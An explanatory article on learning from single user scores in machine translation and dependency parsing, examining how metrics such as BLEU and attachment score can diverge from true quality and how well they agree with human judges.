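# The gap between the score users give and the true objective in learning from feedback

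## Learning from one score per output, and the assumption that the score is the goal

Learning from user feedback is a way to improve a machine learning system without showing it correct answers. The system produces an output, a person or program scores it, and a training algorithm changes the system so that later outputs score higher. A translation service that asks readers for one to five stars can learn this way, as can a chat assistant with a thumbs-up button.

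The method involves two quantities that are easy to confuse. The *objective* is the quality that the designers want the system's outputs to have, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *received score* is the number that the learner gets for an output, which may come from a user, a paid rater, an automatic metric, or a model that predicts what a rater would give. Training uses only the received score. Early research on this kind of learning, in parsing and machine translation, assumed that the received score was exactly the objective, which is called the *equality assumption*. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, acknowledged that this assumption had been "incredibly useful in building algorithms" but called it "highly unrealistic".

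### One input, one output, one score

Unlike a spam filter, which chooses between two labels, a translator or a parser has to make many choices that depend on each other. For example, the right fourth word of a translation depends on the first three. Researchers call such outputs *structured*, and the task of producing them *structured prediction*. Nguyen and colleagues count about $10^{94}$ possible translations for a sentence of twenty words and a vocabulary of 50,000.

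Supervised training handles this by supplying a correct output for every input, such as a professional's reference translation or a tree that a linguist drew. In *bandit structured prediction*, the learner doesn't see the correct output. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one arm learns only what that arm pays. Each round has three steps.

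1. An input $x$ arrives, for instance a sentence to translate.
2. The system produces one output $\hat y$.
3. A score $R(\hat y, x)$ comes back for that output.

The algorithm then updates the system and the next input arrives. Each score carries little information. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce a rating form that Facebook put under its machine translations, with the German sentence *Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt*, the English "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", and five stars. If a reader gave a worse translation two stars, the rating wouldn't show which word was wrong, what the right word was, or how many stars another translation would have earned.

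Learning from one score per output is difficult for two reasons. The learner has to spread one number over all the words of the output, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. It also has to try outputs other than its current best guess, because it gets no information about outputs it never shows, and when it learns from real users, they see every trial. From a random start, nearly all the trials would be nonsense, so researchers usually train a "good-but-not-great" system on existing labelled data first, then improve it using the scores. Simpler tasks can do without this head start. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) trained a system from scratch to mark the noun phrases in a sentence. It reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.923, against 0.935 with full supervision,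 but needed 7.5 million rounds.

People accept such poor information because it is cheap. A bilingual reader can judge a finished translation much faster than write one, so even paid ratings cost far less than paid translations. Non-experts can also rate, including some who speak only one of the two languages, and a platform with users gets their ratings for free. Correcting the machine's output gives more information but takes professional skill. Nguyen and colleagues add that a system that doesn't need expensive data could bring machine translation to languages that developers have so far ignored.

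### The quantity that training pushes up

To write the learning problem down, treat the system as a *policy*: a probability distribution $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$ for each input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the model. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected received score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \hat y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(\hat y, x)\big].$$

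Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs $x$, $\hat y$ is an output sampled from the policy, $R(\hat y, x)$ is the score it receives, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choice of input and output.

No learner can compute this average directly, since that would take a score for every possible output. *Policy gradient* methods get around the problem with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \hat y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(R(\hat y, x) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\big].$$

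The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction in parameter space in which the quantity after it rises fastest, and $b$ is a *baseline*, a reference level for scores that does not depend on the output sampled. For a fixed input, $J$ is the sum over outputs of $R$ times $P_\theta$, so its gradient is the sum of $R$ times $\nabla_\theta P_\theta$. Because $\nabla_\theta P_\theta$ equals $P_\theta \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$, this sum is the average of $R \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ over the policy's own samples. A single sample gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of that average, so one output and its score are enough for one update.

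The baseline changes the noise in the updates but not the average update, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ is zero. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) sets $b$ to the running average of past scores. Without a baseline, an update on a poor translation with a score of 0.2 still raises its probability slightly, because 0.2 is positive. If the average so far is 0.4, the update with the baseline lowers that translation's probability, while an update on an output with a score of 0.7 raises its probability.

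For a translation, $\log P_\theta(\hat y \mid x)$ is a sum over words, so with a single baseline the factor $R - b$ multiplies every word's term equally, whether the word is right or wrong. It therefore takes many samples to separate good word choices from bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the number needed by training a second network to predict the finished translation's score from the words so far, and using that prediction as the baseline at each word.

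The true objective, $R^*(\hat y, x)$, appears in neither formula. The equality assumption is that $R(\hat y, x) = R^*(\hat y, x)$ for every input and output. If it holds, raising $J$ raises the quality that the designers want. If it fails, the gradient is still correct for the expected received score, but not necessarily for the objective, and no step of the algorithm would detect the difference.

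### BLEU

In the translation experiments the received score was nearly always BLEU or a close relative. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed the metric as a quick and inexpensive stand-in for human evaluation, which could take months and consumed labour that nobody could reuse. It compares the machine's output with a human reference translation and counts shared word sequences:

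$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Each $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1 - r/c}$ otherwise, where $r$ is the length of the reference and $c$ is the length of the output.

Take the reference "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and the output "heavy storm over the capital".

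| Sequence length | Sequences in the output | Found in the reference | Share | Share with add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 words | 4 | 2 ("over the", "the capital") | 2/4 | 3/5 |
| 3 words | 3 | 1 ("over the capital") | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 words | 2 | 0 | 0/2 | 1/3 |

The zero in the last row makes the whole product zero. This hardly matters over a test set of thousands of sentences, because BLEU pools the counts before multiplying, and some four-word sequences will match. But when BLEU is computed on a single sentence, a decent translation with no four-word match scores zero, the same as a hopeless one. Sentence-level BLEU therefore needs smoothing. Nguyen and colleagues use a method from Chen and Cherry (2014), *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, that adds one to both the matches and the totals for sequences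 of two or more words. The score becomes $(0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.333)^{1/4} = 0.08^{1/4} \approx 0.53$. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty.

Smoothing can favour incomplete translations. The fragment "over the capital" leaves out the storm, but all its sequences match, so after smoothing every share is 1 and only the brevity penalty lowers the score, to $e^{1 - 5/3} \approx 0.51$. Nguyen and colleagues also add one to the lengths when they compute the penalty, which gives $e^{1 - 6/4} \approx 0.61$. On this one sentence, the fragment scores higher than the nearly perfect translation, so an algorithm that maximised the score would move towards the fragment.

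### Attachment score

A dependency parser links every word of a sentence to one parent word, and the main verb to an artificial root. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) uses a convention in which a preposition's parent is its noun, and the relation between them is called "case". The *unlabelled attachment score* (UAS) is the share of words that the parser links to the correct parent. The *labelled attachment score* (LAS) counts a word only if the parser also names the relation correctly, for example as subject or object.

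Suppose a parser reads "She ate pizza with friends" and attaches "friends" to "pizza".

| Word | Correct parent | Parser's choice |
|---|---|---|
| She | ate | ate |
| ate | root | root |
| pizza | ate | ate |
| with | friends | friends |
| friends | ate | pizza |

Four of the five words have the right parent, so UAS is 4/5, or 0.8. LAS can't be higher than UAS, because a word with the wrong parent counts as wrong in both. If the parser had also labelled "pizza" as a subject, UAS would stay at 0.8 and LAS would fall to 0.6. The one wrong link changes the meaning of the sentence by making the friends a topping rather than company, but it lowers UAS by the same amount as a wrong link on a minor particle would.

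BLEU and attachment score can be computed only if someone has already written a reference translation or drawn the correct parse tree. A reader can at least form an opinion of a translation, but hardly any user of a system that contains a parser ever sees a parse, let alone counts the correct links in it.

### Where the assumption entered translation

The assumption that the score is the goal came from a sensible change to supervised learning. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, first presented at a conference in 2015, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) start from the supervised problem, where the system minimises an expected loss $\Delta_y(y')$, the penalty for producing $y'$ when the reference is $y$. Computing this loss requires a reference. When there is none, they "pass the evaluation of the loss function to the user".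 The user's verdict $\Delta(y')$ replaces $\Delta_y(y')$, and the algorithm minimises its expectation.

The method was meant for cases like the live translation of a speech, where a listener has time for one quick judgement at most. In the experiment, however, a program supplied the judgements. A translation system trained on proceedings of the European Parliament had to adapt to French-to-English news commentary by re-ranking lists of up to 5,000 candidate translations. For each sampled candidate, the program computed 1 − BLEU against a reference translation hidden from the learner, and passed the result to the learner as the user's loss.

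The bandit learner raised BLEU on a separate test set from the original system's 0.2579 to 0.2705. This was a little under half the gain of a system tuned on news references, which scored 0.2854. Training took up to 100 passes over 43,194 sentences, or about 4.3 million simulated ratings. A real reader spending ten seconds on each rating would need about 12,000 hours.

Even with the reference fixed, the BLEU score the simulated user gave a translation depended heavily on the smoothing method, a technical choice unrelated to translation. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy replaced counts of zero with 0.01, which gives "heavy storm over the capital" a score of $(0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.333 \times 0.005)^{1/4} \approx 0.16$. Add-one smoothing gives it 0.53.

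In follow-up work, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues stated the liberal reading of user feedback more openly. They wrote that the feedback is in general independent of any reference, and they explicitly allowed several different outputs to have zero loss, which seems right for translation, since a sentence can have many good versions. But their simulated user again returned 1 − BLEU against one reference, a loss that is zero for practically nothing except a copy of that reference. They also tried weaker feedback, in which the user only indicates which of two translations is better. This learner did best on the translation task, with a BLEU score of 0.273 after 115,000 rounds, against 0.267 after 370,000 rounds for the learner with a numerical score for single outputs. Comparisons require less from a user, and they relax the assumption that the score equals the goal, since only the order of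 the two scores has to be right, but in this simulation the order also came from BLEU.

Kreutzer and colleagues applied the method to neural networks and separated the training score from the reported metric, at least formally. Their simulated user returned gGLEU, which pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of two shares: the share of the output's sequences found in the reference, and the share of the reference's sequences found in the output. "Heavy storm over the capital" and the reference each have 14 sequences and share 7, so the output scores 0.50. The fragment "over the capital" matches only 6 of the reference's 14 and scores 0.43, so gGLEU sensibly ranks it lower. Measured in BLEU, the system with the running-average baseline gained 4.08 points on news commentary, about two thirds of what the same model gained from the actual references, and 5.89 points on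 transcripts of TED talks. The baseline alone accounted for roughly one point.

This is weak evidence that learning tolerates a gap between the received score and the quantity that matters, because the two metrics are closely related. Kreutzer and colleagues chose gGLEU for its good correlation with BLEU over a whole test set, and both metrics count overlaps with the same hidden translation.

### Where it entered parsing

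*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) is the usual citation for parsing. It presents a theory of learning from one score per output and reports parsing experiments with UAS as the loss, but the experiments did not test that theory.

The theoretical part describes a setting called the structured contextual bandit. The learner builds its output step by step, for example with the actions of a parser that reads a sentence from left to right. It starts with a *reference policy*, an existing system that is worth improving on, such as the hand-written rules that lay out a web page. On most inputs the learner follows what it has learned so far. On a small random share of inputs it explores by picking one step at random, taking a random action there and completing the output. It then uses the single loss it receives to update its estimate of the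 loss that action leads to. The reference policy has no access to correct answers, but the loss in the formulas is $\ell(y^*, \hat y)$, a distance between the output and the true output $y^*$. The quality guarantee for the learner uses the same $\ell$, so the set-up assumes that the score equals the objective.

The experiments used the paper's main algorithm, which assumes full supervision. At every step of every sentence, it tries each available action and completes the parse to compute the loss. With three actions per step, it gets about three losses per step, whereas a user would give one per sentence. Two of the three reference policies also used labelled data. The optimal one used the correct tree to find the best action still available, and the second used it only in the obvious cases. The third chose arbitrary legal actions and so needed no tree, but computing the training losses still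 required one. The algorithm performed well, with a UAS of 90.5 under the optimal reference policy and 89.4 under the arbitrary one, but these results don't measure how well it would learn from users.

Three years later, Daumé, Langford and Sharaf (2018) tested parsing with one score per sentence in *Residual Loss Prediction*. They report that the 2015 paper analysed its bandit algorithm without running it, and that the algorithm failed to learn when Sharaf and Daumé ran it in 2017. Sharaf and Daumé got it to learn by asking the user for additional feedback. The 2018 method needs no extra feedback and addresses credit assignment directly by learning to predict how much each step will contribute to the final loss.

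Their example is a tagger that labels the word class of each of the five words in "International Conference for Learning Representations". It makes two mistakes: it calls "International" a noun and "Learning" a verb. The learner receives only the total loss, 2. If it was trying a new choice at "Learning" and predicts losses of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 for the other four words, those predictions add up to 1. It attributes the remaining loss, 2 − 1 = 1, to the choice at "Learning", which is the correct amount here.

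The parser in this study started from a policy learned on labelled tweets, then went once through newspaper text and received one loss per sentence. This was a true bandit protocol, but the user was a program that computed the loss from the newspaper corpus's correct trees. The method cut the training error by about half, though a clear gap to full supervision remained. The paper names UAS as the loss, but its plotted losses run well above 1, so the program presumably returned the number of wrongly attached words. Such a loss is a sum over words, the easiest kind to divide up. When Daumé, Langford and Sharaf combined the per-step losses non-additively in a further experiment, the method needed about 40,000 steps instead of 20,000 to learn a good breakdown. Nobody has shown that a person's overall verdict on a sentence is a sum over its words.

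### What the assumption bought

The most visible return was a set of theorems. Sokolov and colleagues proved in their first paper that, with suitably decreasing step sizes, the algorithm converges to a critical point of the expected loss, which is a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point need not be the global best, or even the best in its own neighbourhood, but the result covers unseen inputs as well as those in the training data. Chang and colleagues bounded the *regret*, the average amount by which the learner's loss exceeds that of a comparison policy. Their comparison mixes the reference policy with the best single-step changes to the learned policy, and the bound is

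$$\text{Regret} = O\!\left((KT)^{2/3}\left(\frac{\log(N|\Pi|)}{N}\right)^{1/3} + T\,\delta_{\text{class}}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of inputs, $K$ the number of actions at each step, $T$ the number of steps per output, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies available to the learner, and $\delta_{\text{class}}$ a penalty that remains if none of those policies is good enough. Because of the cube root, halving the first term takes about eight times as many inputs. *Residual Loss Prediction* has similar guarantees. All of these results are about the loss that the learner receives, so they apply to quality only if that loss is the objective.

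The second benefit was that experiments cost less. A program that computes BLEU can score millions of outputs without paid raters, and it always gives the same output the same score. Researchers could repeat an experiment with different random seeds, compare algorithms on identical feedback, and measure success as the fraction of the gap to a supervised system that an algorithm closed. This is a good design for finding out whether an algorithm can learn anything at all from one number per output, which was far from obvious in 2015.

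Simulating feedback with hidden references is a poor way to find out what happens when the score is wrong. The translation experiments used these references to compute the score the system received, to choose the settings and the version of the model to keep, and to grade the final result. A flaw in BLEU as a measure of translation would have affected all three, and the curves would have looked just as good. Someone who trains on real ratings also has to choose settings and a model version without references, unless they pay for some.

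Sokolov and colleagues acknowledged this at the end of the first paper, writing that for feedback from people, per-sentence BLEU "might not be the best metric". They planned to look at ratings on Likert scales, which usually have five or seven points, and at HTER, which measures how much editing a person has to do to repair a translation. They had also noticed that BLEU was an awkward signal for learning from single outputs even in simulation, because the test loss moved in jumps, whereas the learner that used pairwise comparisons progressed smoothly.

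### Four objections

Nguyen and colleagues turned such doubts into a list of problems that anyone training on user feedback must account for. They then built a simulation that uses distorted BLEU scores to imitate the ratings of imperfect raters. The same problems apply to any task with human scores.

1. **Imperfect correlation.** The metric that the designers care about, say the ratings of experts, may not correlate perfectly with the measure that shaped the starting system, such as BLEU or the likelihood of reference translations. A system that looks nearly finished by the old measure can have a long way to go by the new one.

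2. **Coarse ratings.** People give thumbs up or thumbs down, or one of five stars, where BLEU gives any number between 0 and 1. "Heavy storm over the capital" and "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" may both get a thumbs up, and then the score contains no reason to move from the first to the second.

3. **High variance.** Different raters give different scores to the same output. $R(\hat y, x)$ is then a random draw, and a single rating can be far from $R^*(\hat y, x)$ even when the average over many raters would be exactly right.

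4. **Skew.** A rater may think that all of the system's outputs are poor, or be pleased with nearly everything. In that case the average itself is off, and collecting more ratings from the same people only produces a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

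## Checking whether BLEU and attachment score agree with human judgement

Imperfect correlation is the only one of these four problems that designers can measure before training starts. They ask people to judge a batch of outputs, compute the metric on the same outputs and check how well the two sets of scores agree. The result depends on whether they compare single outputs or whole systems, because a metric can rank systems well and still do little better than chance on single outputs.

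### Single outputs and whole systems

To compare systems, researchers average each system's human scores and metric scores over a test set and check whether the two rankings match. To compare single outputs, they take two translations of the same sentence and check whether the one people scored higher also has the higher metric score.

Averaging over a test set can hide a metric's errors on individual outputs. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and the metric's score for each output is off by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 20 points. If two outputs differ by 2 points in quality, the better one gets the higher score about 53% of the time. If two systems differ by the same 2 points in average quality, averaging over 2,000 sentences reduces the standard deviation of the error in the difference from about 28 points to 0.6, and the better system gets the higher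 score more than 99.9% of the time.

A learner that gets one score per output needs the metric to agree with human judgement on single outputs, because its updates depend on differences between those scores, not on comparisons of whole systems. Training averages over many updates, so errors that fall at random across sentences partly cancel. But BLEU's error on a given output is the same every time that output comes up, and its errors on similar outputs are similar, so more training doesn't average them away.

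Checking a metric against human judgement has to involve comparing outputs for the same input. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, so a metric that only gave low scores to difficult sentences would correlate with human scores across outputs for different sentences, even if it couldn't tell a good translation from a bad one of the same sentence. It also helps to sample several outputs per input from the system to be trained, because the learner will compare outputs like those. The studies below compare outputs from different systems instead, so their results only partly apply here.

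### How BLEU misjudges a single sentence

These are the scores that BLEU with add-one smoothing gives four outputs against the reference "heavy thunderstorm over the capital".

| Output | BLEU | Departure from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| heavy thunderstorm over the desert | 0.75 | wrong place |
| over the capital heavy thunderstorm | 0.60 | scrambled order |
| heavy storm over the capital | 0.53 | near-synonym |
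| heavy thunderstorm above the capital | 0.45 | another preposition |

Most readers would rank these in roughly the opposite order. "Desert" lowers the score only a little because it is the last word and breaks just one sequence each of two, three and four words. "Storm" is the second word and breaks two of each. "Above" is in the middle and breaks two of the four two-word sequences and all the longer ones. When one word differs from the reference, the size of the penalty depends on the word's position, regardless of its meaning, so "city" in place of "desert" would also score 0.75.

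A second reference would help with the synonyms. If another translator had written "heavy storm over the capital", that output would score a perfect 1, while the output with "desert" would stay at 0.75. But each extra reference means paying for another professional translation, and no affordable number would cover every good translation of a long sentence.

In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) pointed out that a translation can be reordered in a vast number of ways without changing its BLEU score, and that no reader would accept most of the results. They also described a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems in which the system people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. They concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

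### BLEU in the WMT contests

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest for translation metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0 to 100.

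For whole systems, the organisers measured agreement by *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA). For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value $p^H$, which is close to 0 or 1 when one system is clearly better and close to 0.5 when the data can't separate them. The same test on the metric's scores gives $p^m$. Then

$$\text{SPA} = 1 - \text{average of } |p^H - p^m| \text{ over all pairs of systems.}$$

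A metric therefore loses much more for getting a clear comparison wrong than for getting a close one wrong. For single outputs, the measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same source on which the metric and the annotator agree, either about which is better or that the two are tied. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Metric | Basis of the score | Whole systems | Single outputs |
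|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | general language model, prompted for a rating | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word meanings to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | word sequences shared with the reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | language model trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
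| COMET-22 | smaller network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | trained on ratings, input is the translation alone | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | trained on ratings, input is the source alone | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The two Sentinel metrics are controls that deliberately lack information a metric should need. Sentinel-src gives all translations of a sentence the same score, so every comparison is a tie, and it is right only when the annotator also recorded one. Sentinel-cand has neither the source nor a reference, so its score can depend only on how the translation reads. It still agrees with the annotator on 49% of pairs, against 54% for BLEU. For single outputs, then, comparing the text with a professional translation gained BLEU about five percentage points over Sentinel-cand.

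BLEU did respectably at ranking whole systems, even by a stricter measure. Lavie and colleagues measured how often each metric put a pair of systems in the same order as people did, and BLEU did so for 77% of pairs.

Simple overlap metrics beat trained ones, which hadn't happened in recent years and surprised the organisers. They suggest several causes, including deliberately difficult source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages, but call for more analysis. They were able to test one other explanation, that some competing translation systems had used metrics such as COMET during training. When they included only systems unlikely to have done so, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU at 0.769. So BLEU's lead over COMET-22 was probably due more to the systems in the contest than to either metric.

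The organisers also tested whether metrics could detect disasters, defined as translations people rated below 10 out of 100. In English-to-Serbian, for example, some systems wrote in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. With the best possible cut-off score, BLEU detected disasters in Serbian with an F1 of 18%, against 73% for the language model Claude 4 and 86% for a second human annotator. For Russian, all three did badly, at 9%, 16% and 13% respectively.

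Faults in the references also affect BLEU scores. In three language pairs, annotators had ranked the professional reference below several machine translations, and BLEU's agreement with human judgement of whole systems was about 0.15 lower there than in the pairs with the best references. Several language models that used no reference did better on the pairs with poor references.

The 2026 edition shows an even clearer difference between scoring single outputs and scoring whole systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's translation team, reproduces the edition's results for eight language directions, including those for spBLEU, which applies BLEU to pieces of words and had come within 0.015 of BLEU on both measures the year before. On whole systems, the best official entry, Gemini 3.6 Flash prompted as a judge, scored 0.924 and spBLEU scored 0.885. On single outputs, measured by the correlation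 between differences in human score and differences in metric score, Gemini scored 0.736 and spBLEU 0.566. COMET-22 scored higher than spBLEU on single outputs, at 0.610, but lower on whole systems, at 0.862.

Language models had been poor judges of single outputs in 2025. The change may be due to the newer models, but it may also be due to the new measure, which gives credit for getting the size of a difference right and doesn't depend on ties. The references had also changed, since WMT (2026) announced that they would be machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected. Overlap with a reference may therefore partly measure how closely an output resembles those of the system that produced the reference.

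### Which people, judging which systems

All these figures depend on the human scores being right, but people disagree about translations, and different groups disagree systematically. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators assess translations from the top WMT 2020 systems for English to German and Chinese to English, which crowd workers had already ranked. The professionals saw the whole document and marked each error by type and severity, using a scheme known as Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd's, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine output. Some automatic metrics built on pre-trained language models agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

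The error scheme probably contributes to such differences. MQM usually deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. "Desert" for "capital" is a major error, while "storm" for "thunderstorm" would lose one point or none, so a professional correctly gives the output with "desert" the lower score. A rater who speaks only English and sees only the English text cannot know that "desert" is wrong.

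High agreement between a metric and cheap raters shows that the metric tracks what those raters notice, which may be mostly how smoothly the text reads. If the objective is accuracy in medical leaflets, the raters must be able to find errors of meaning. If the objective is to satisfy ordinary readers, professionals may be the wrong judges, since they penalise errors that ordinary readers never notice.

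Even a single group of judges doesn't provide one fixed standard. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, divide the professionals' penalties into adequacy errors, which distort the meaning, and fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. The overall ranking of systems follows whichever kind of error varies more among them. They express the balance as

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2},$$

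where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the adequacy penalties across systems and $\sigma_f^2$ that of the fluency penalties.

Suppose three systems have adequacy penalties of 2, 4 and 6 and fluency penalties of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Their totals are 3.5, 5 and 6.5, and $\beta$ is about 0.94. A metric that measured only fluency, but measured it perfectly, would rank them in the reverse of the correct order. If all three systems had the same adequacy penalty, the same metric would rank them correctly. Shayegh and Kazemi report that $\beta$ differs a lot between WMT datasets because the competing systems differ. They propose weighting the systems in a test so that its designers can choose the value of $\beta$.

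The selection of systems can also distort a check in a simpler way. Shayegh and Kazemi cite a 2020 finding by Mathur and colleagues that ordinary correlation is very sensitive to outliers. One very bad system, which any metric would rank last, can produce a high correlation even if the metric orders the rest at random. This was one reason WMT moved to comparing pairs.

Individual judges are also noisy. Tencent's team asked ten annotators with degrees in English to score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. Given two translations of the same text, annotators preferred the one with the higher expert-revised average of all ten scores only 54.7% of the time, and the best annotator did so 61.3% of the time. That average included the annotators' own scores, which should have raised their agreement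 with it.

The 2025 WMT figures for single outputs are mostly based on one annotation per translation. Noise in these human scores kept every metric from coming close to 1 and explains part of BLEU's shortfall. A designer running this kind of check needs several judgements per output to tell a bad metric from an inconsistent rater.

### What BLEU is still good for

BLEU is still used despite criticism because it is cheap and reproducible. Two laboratories that use the same program, settings and references will get the same score for the same translations. Scores from language models can vary between runs. When Tencent's team scored each translation ten times with its own judge, built on two language models, the average standard deviation was 3.3 points.

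A large difference in BLEU is also informative. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems must differ by 3.0 BLEU points on the 100-point scale before one can be 80% confident that people would find a significant difference in the same direction. A difference of 0.87 points was enough for 80% confidence that the BLEU difference was itself statistically significant, which means only that it would probably persist on another sample of sentences. Both thresholds are above the 0.5 points that researchers have commonly treated as a real improvement.

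By this threshold, the gain of 1.3 points in the first translation experiment by Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy is too small for people to notice reliably, while Kreutzer and colleagues' gains of 4.1 and 5.9 points are large enough. The comparison is rough because the threshold pools 14 language pairs and comes from recent systems, most of which had not been tuned towards BLEU. It may therefore be too low for a system trained on BLEU or a similar metric.

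Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems built in similar ways, but objected to using it to compare very different kinds of system. The uses they accepted are roughly those where BLEU's errors cancel. Two versions of one system tend to choose the same synonyms and word order, so BLEU lowers both scores for the same harmless departures from the reference, and the remaining difference is more likely to reflect quality. But the errors cancel only over a whole test set, which is little help to a learner that has to choose between "storm" and "desert" in one sentence.

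### Linguists as judges of parses

Parsing also raises the question of who should judge, since an ordinary user can't read a dependency tree. Attachment score counts every word equally. In "She ate pizza with friends", attaching "with" to "ate" lowers UAS to 0.8, and so does attaching "friends" to "pizza", but only the second error changes who ate what with whom.

In *Do dependency parsing metrics correlate with human judgments?*, Plank, Martínez Alonso and colleagues (2015) tested whether such differences matter to experts. They trained two parsers, Malt and MST, on each of five languages and selected up to 200 test sentences per language on which the parsers disagreed, 984 in all. For each sentence, two to four of seven linguists experienced in drawing dependency trees saw both trees and chose the better one. They didn't know which parser had produced each tree or what the official correct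 tree was.

Plank and colleagues combined the votes with a statistical model that accounts for how reliable each annotator is, and correlated the result with seven metrics. The table shows the two attachment scores. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The last three columns give the average share of sentences on which two linguists, or a linguist and a metric, favoured the same tree.

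| Language | Correlation, LAS | Correlation, UAS | Linguists with each other | Linguists with LAS | Linguists with UAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.547 | 0.541 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.705 |
| Spanish | 0.478 | 0.437 | 0.601 | 0.663 | 0.644 |
| Danish | 0.297 | 0.331 | 0.768 | 0.838 | 0.848 |
| German | 0.466 | 0.453 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| Croatian | 0.540 | 0.397 | 0.800 | 0.755 | 0.700 |

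Across all languages, LAS correlated best with human judgement, at 0.457, but the difference from UAS, which scored 0.425, was not statistically significant. A variant of UAS that is lenient about the direction of a link scored 0.448. The number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other had a correlation of 0.361, and the share of correct relation labels, regardless of attachment, had one of 0.324. Metrics that count a verb as correct only if all its dependents are right did worst, at 0.195 without labels and 0.126 with them, probably because they are too strict.

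Plank and colleagues call these correlations weak and contrast them with values above 0.8 for BLEU and for ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries. But the high value for BLEU in Papineni and colleagues' original paper came from comparing the average scores of five systems, whereas the parsing study measured agreement on single sentences. BLEU would also do much worse on single sentences, so the contrast is less damning than it looks. Sentence-level correlations, like those in the parsing study, are the relevant ones for a learner.

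In Spanish, Danish and German, the linguists agreed with LAS more often than with each other, but that doesn't make LAS as good as a linguist. If two people each choose the better tree 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree with each other on 68% of sentences and with a perfect judge on 80%. LAS is computed from a fixed tree, so lapses of attention don't affect it, and it can agree with tired or uncertain people more often than they agree with each other. The English and Croatian results are more telling because the linguists agreed with each other more often than with LAS, so they must have shared some standard that LAS doesn't measure.

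To find out what that standard was, two of the researchers examined the sentences where LAS favoured one tree and at least three quarters of the linguists favoured the other. There were only 35 in English and 27 in Spanish. In 86% of the English cases and 67% of the Spanish ones, the linguists had apparently chosen the tree with better attachments over the one with better labels. About a third of those choices concerned the root, the sentence's main predicate. The linguists seemed to prioritise the sentence's overall structure.

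When Plank and colleagues gave more weight to links near the root, the correlation with human judgement hardly improved, rising from 0.547 to 0.552 for English and from 0.297 to 0.338 for Danish. They had evidence of a human preference but no metric that captured it.

### Content words and later tasks

The two mistakes in the pizza sentence suggest another remedy, giving more weight to nouns, verbs and adjectives than to words like "with". Plank and colleagues found some support for it. In English, LAS on content words alone correlated with the linguists' choices at 0.522, and LAS on function words alone at 0.175. The pattern was the same in German (0.423 against 0.263) and Spanish (0.403 against 0.228).

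The difference was not significant in Danish or Croatian. The Danish trees use a different convention, in which a preposition is the parent of its noun. "With" would then link "friends" to the verb, so giving "with" the wrong parent would change the meaning. Whether function words matter therefore depends partly on how the annotators drew the trees.

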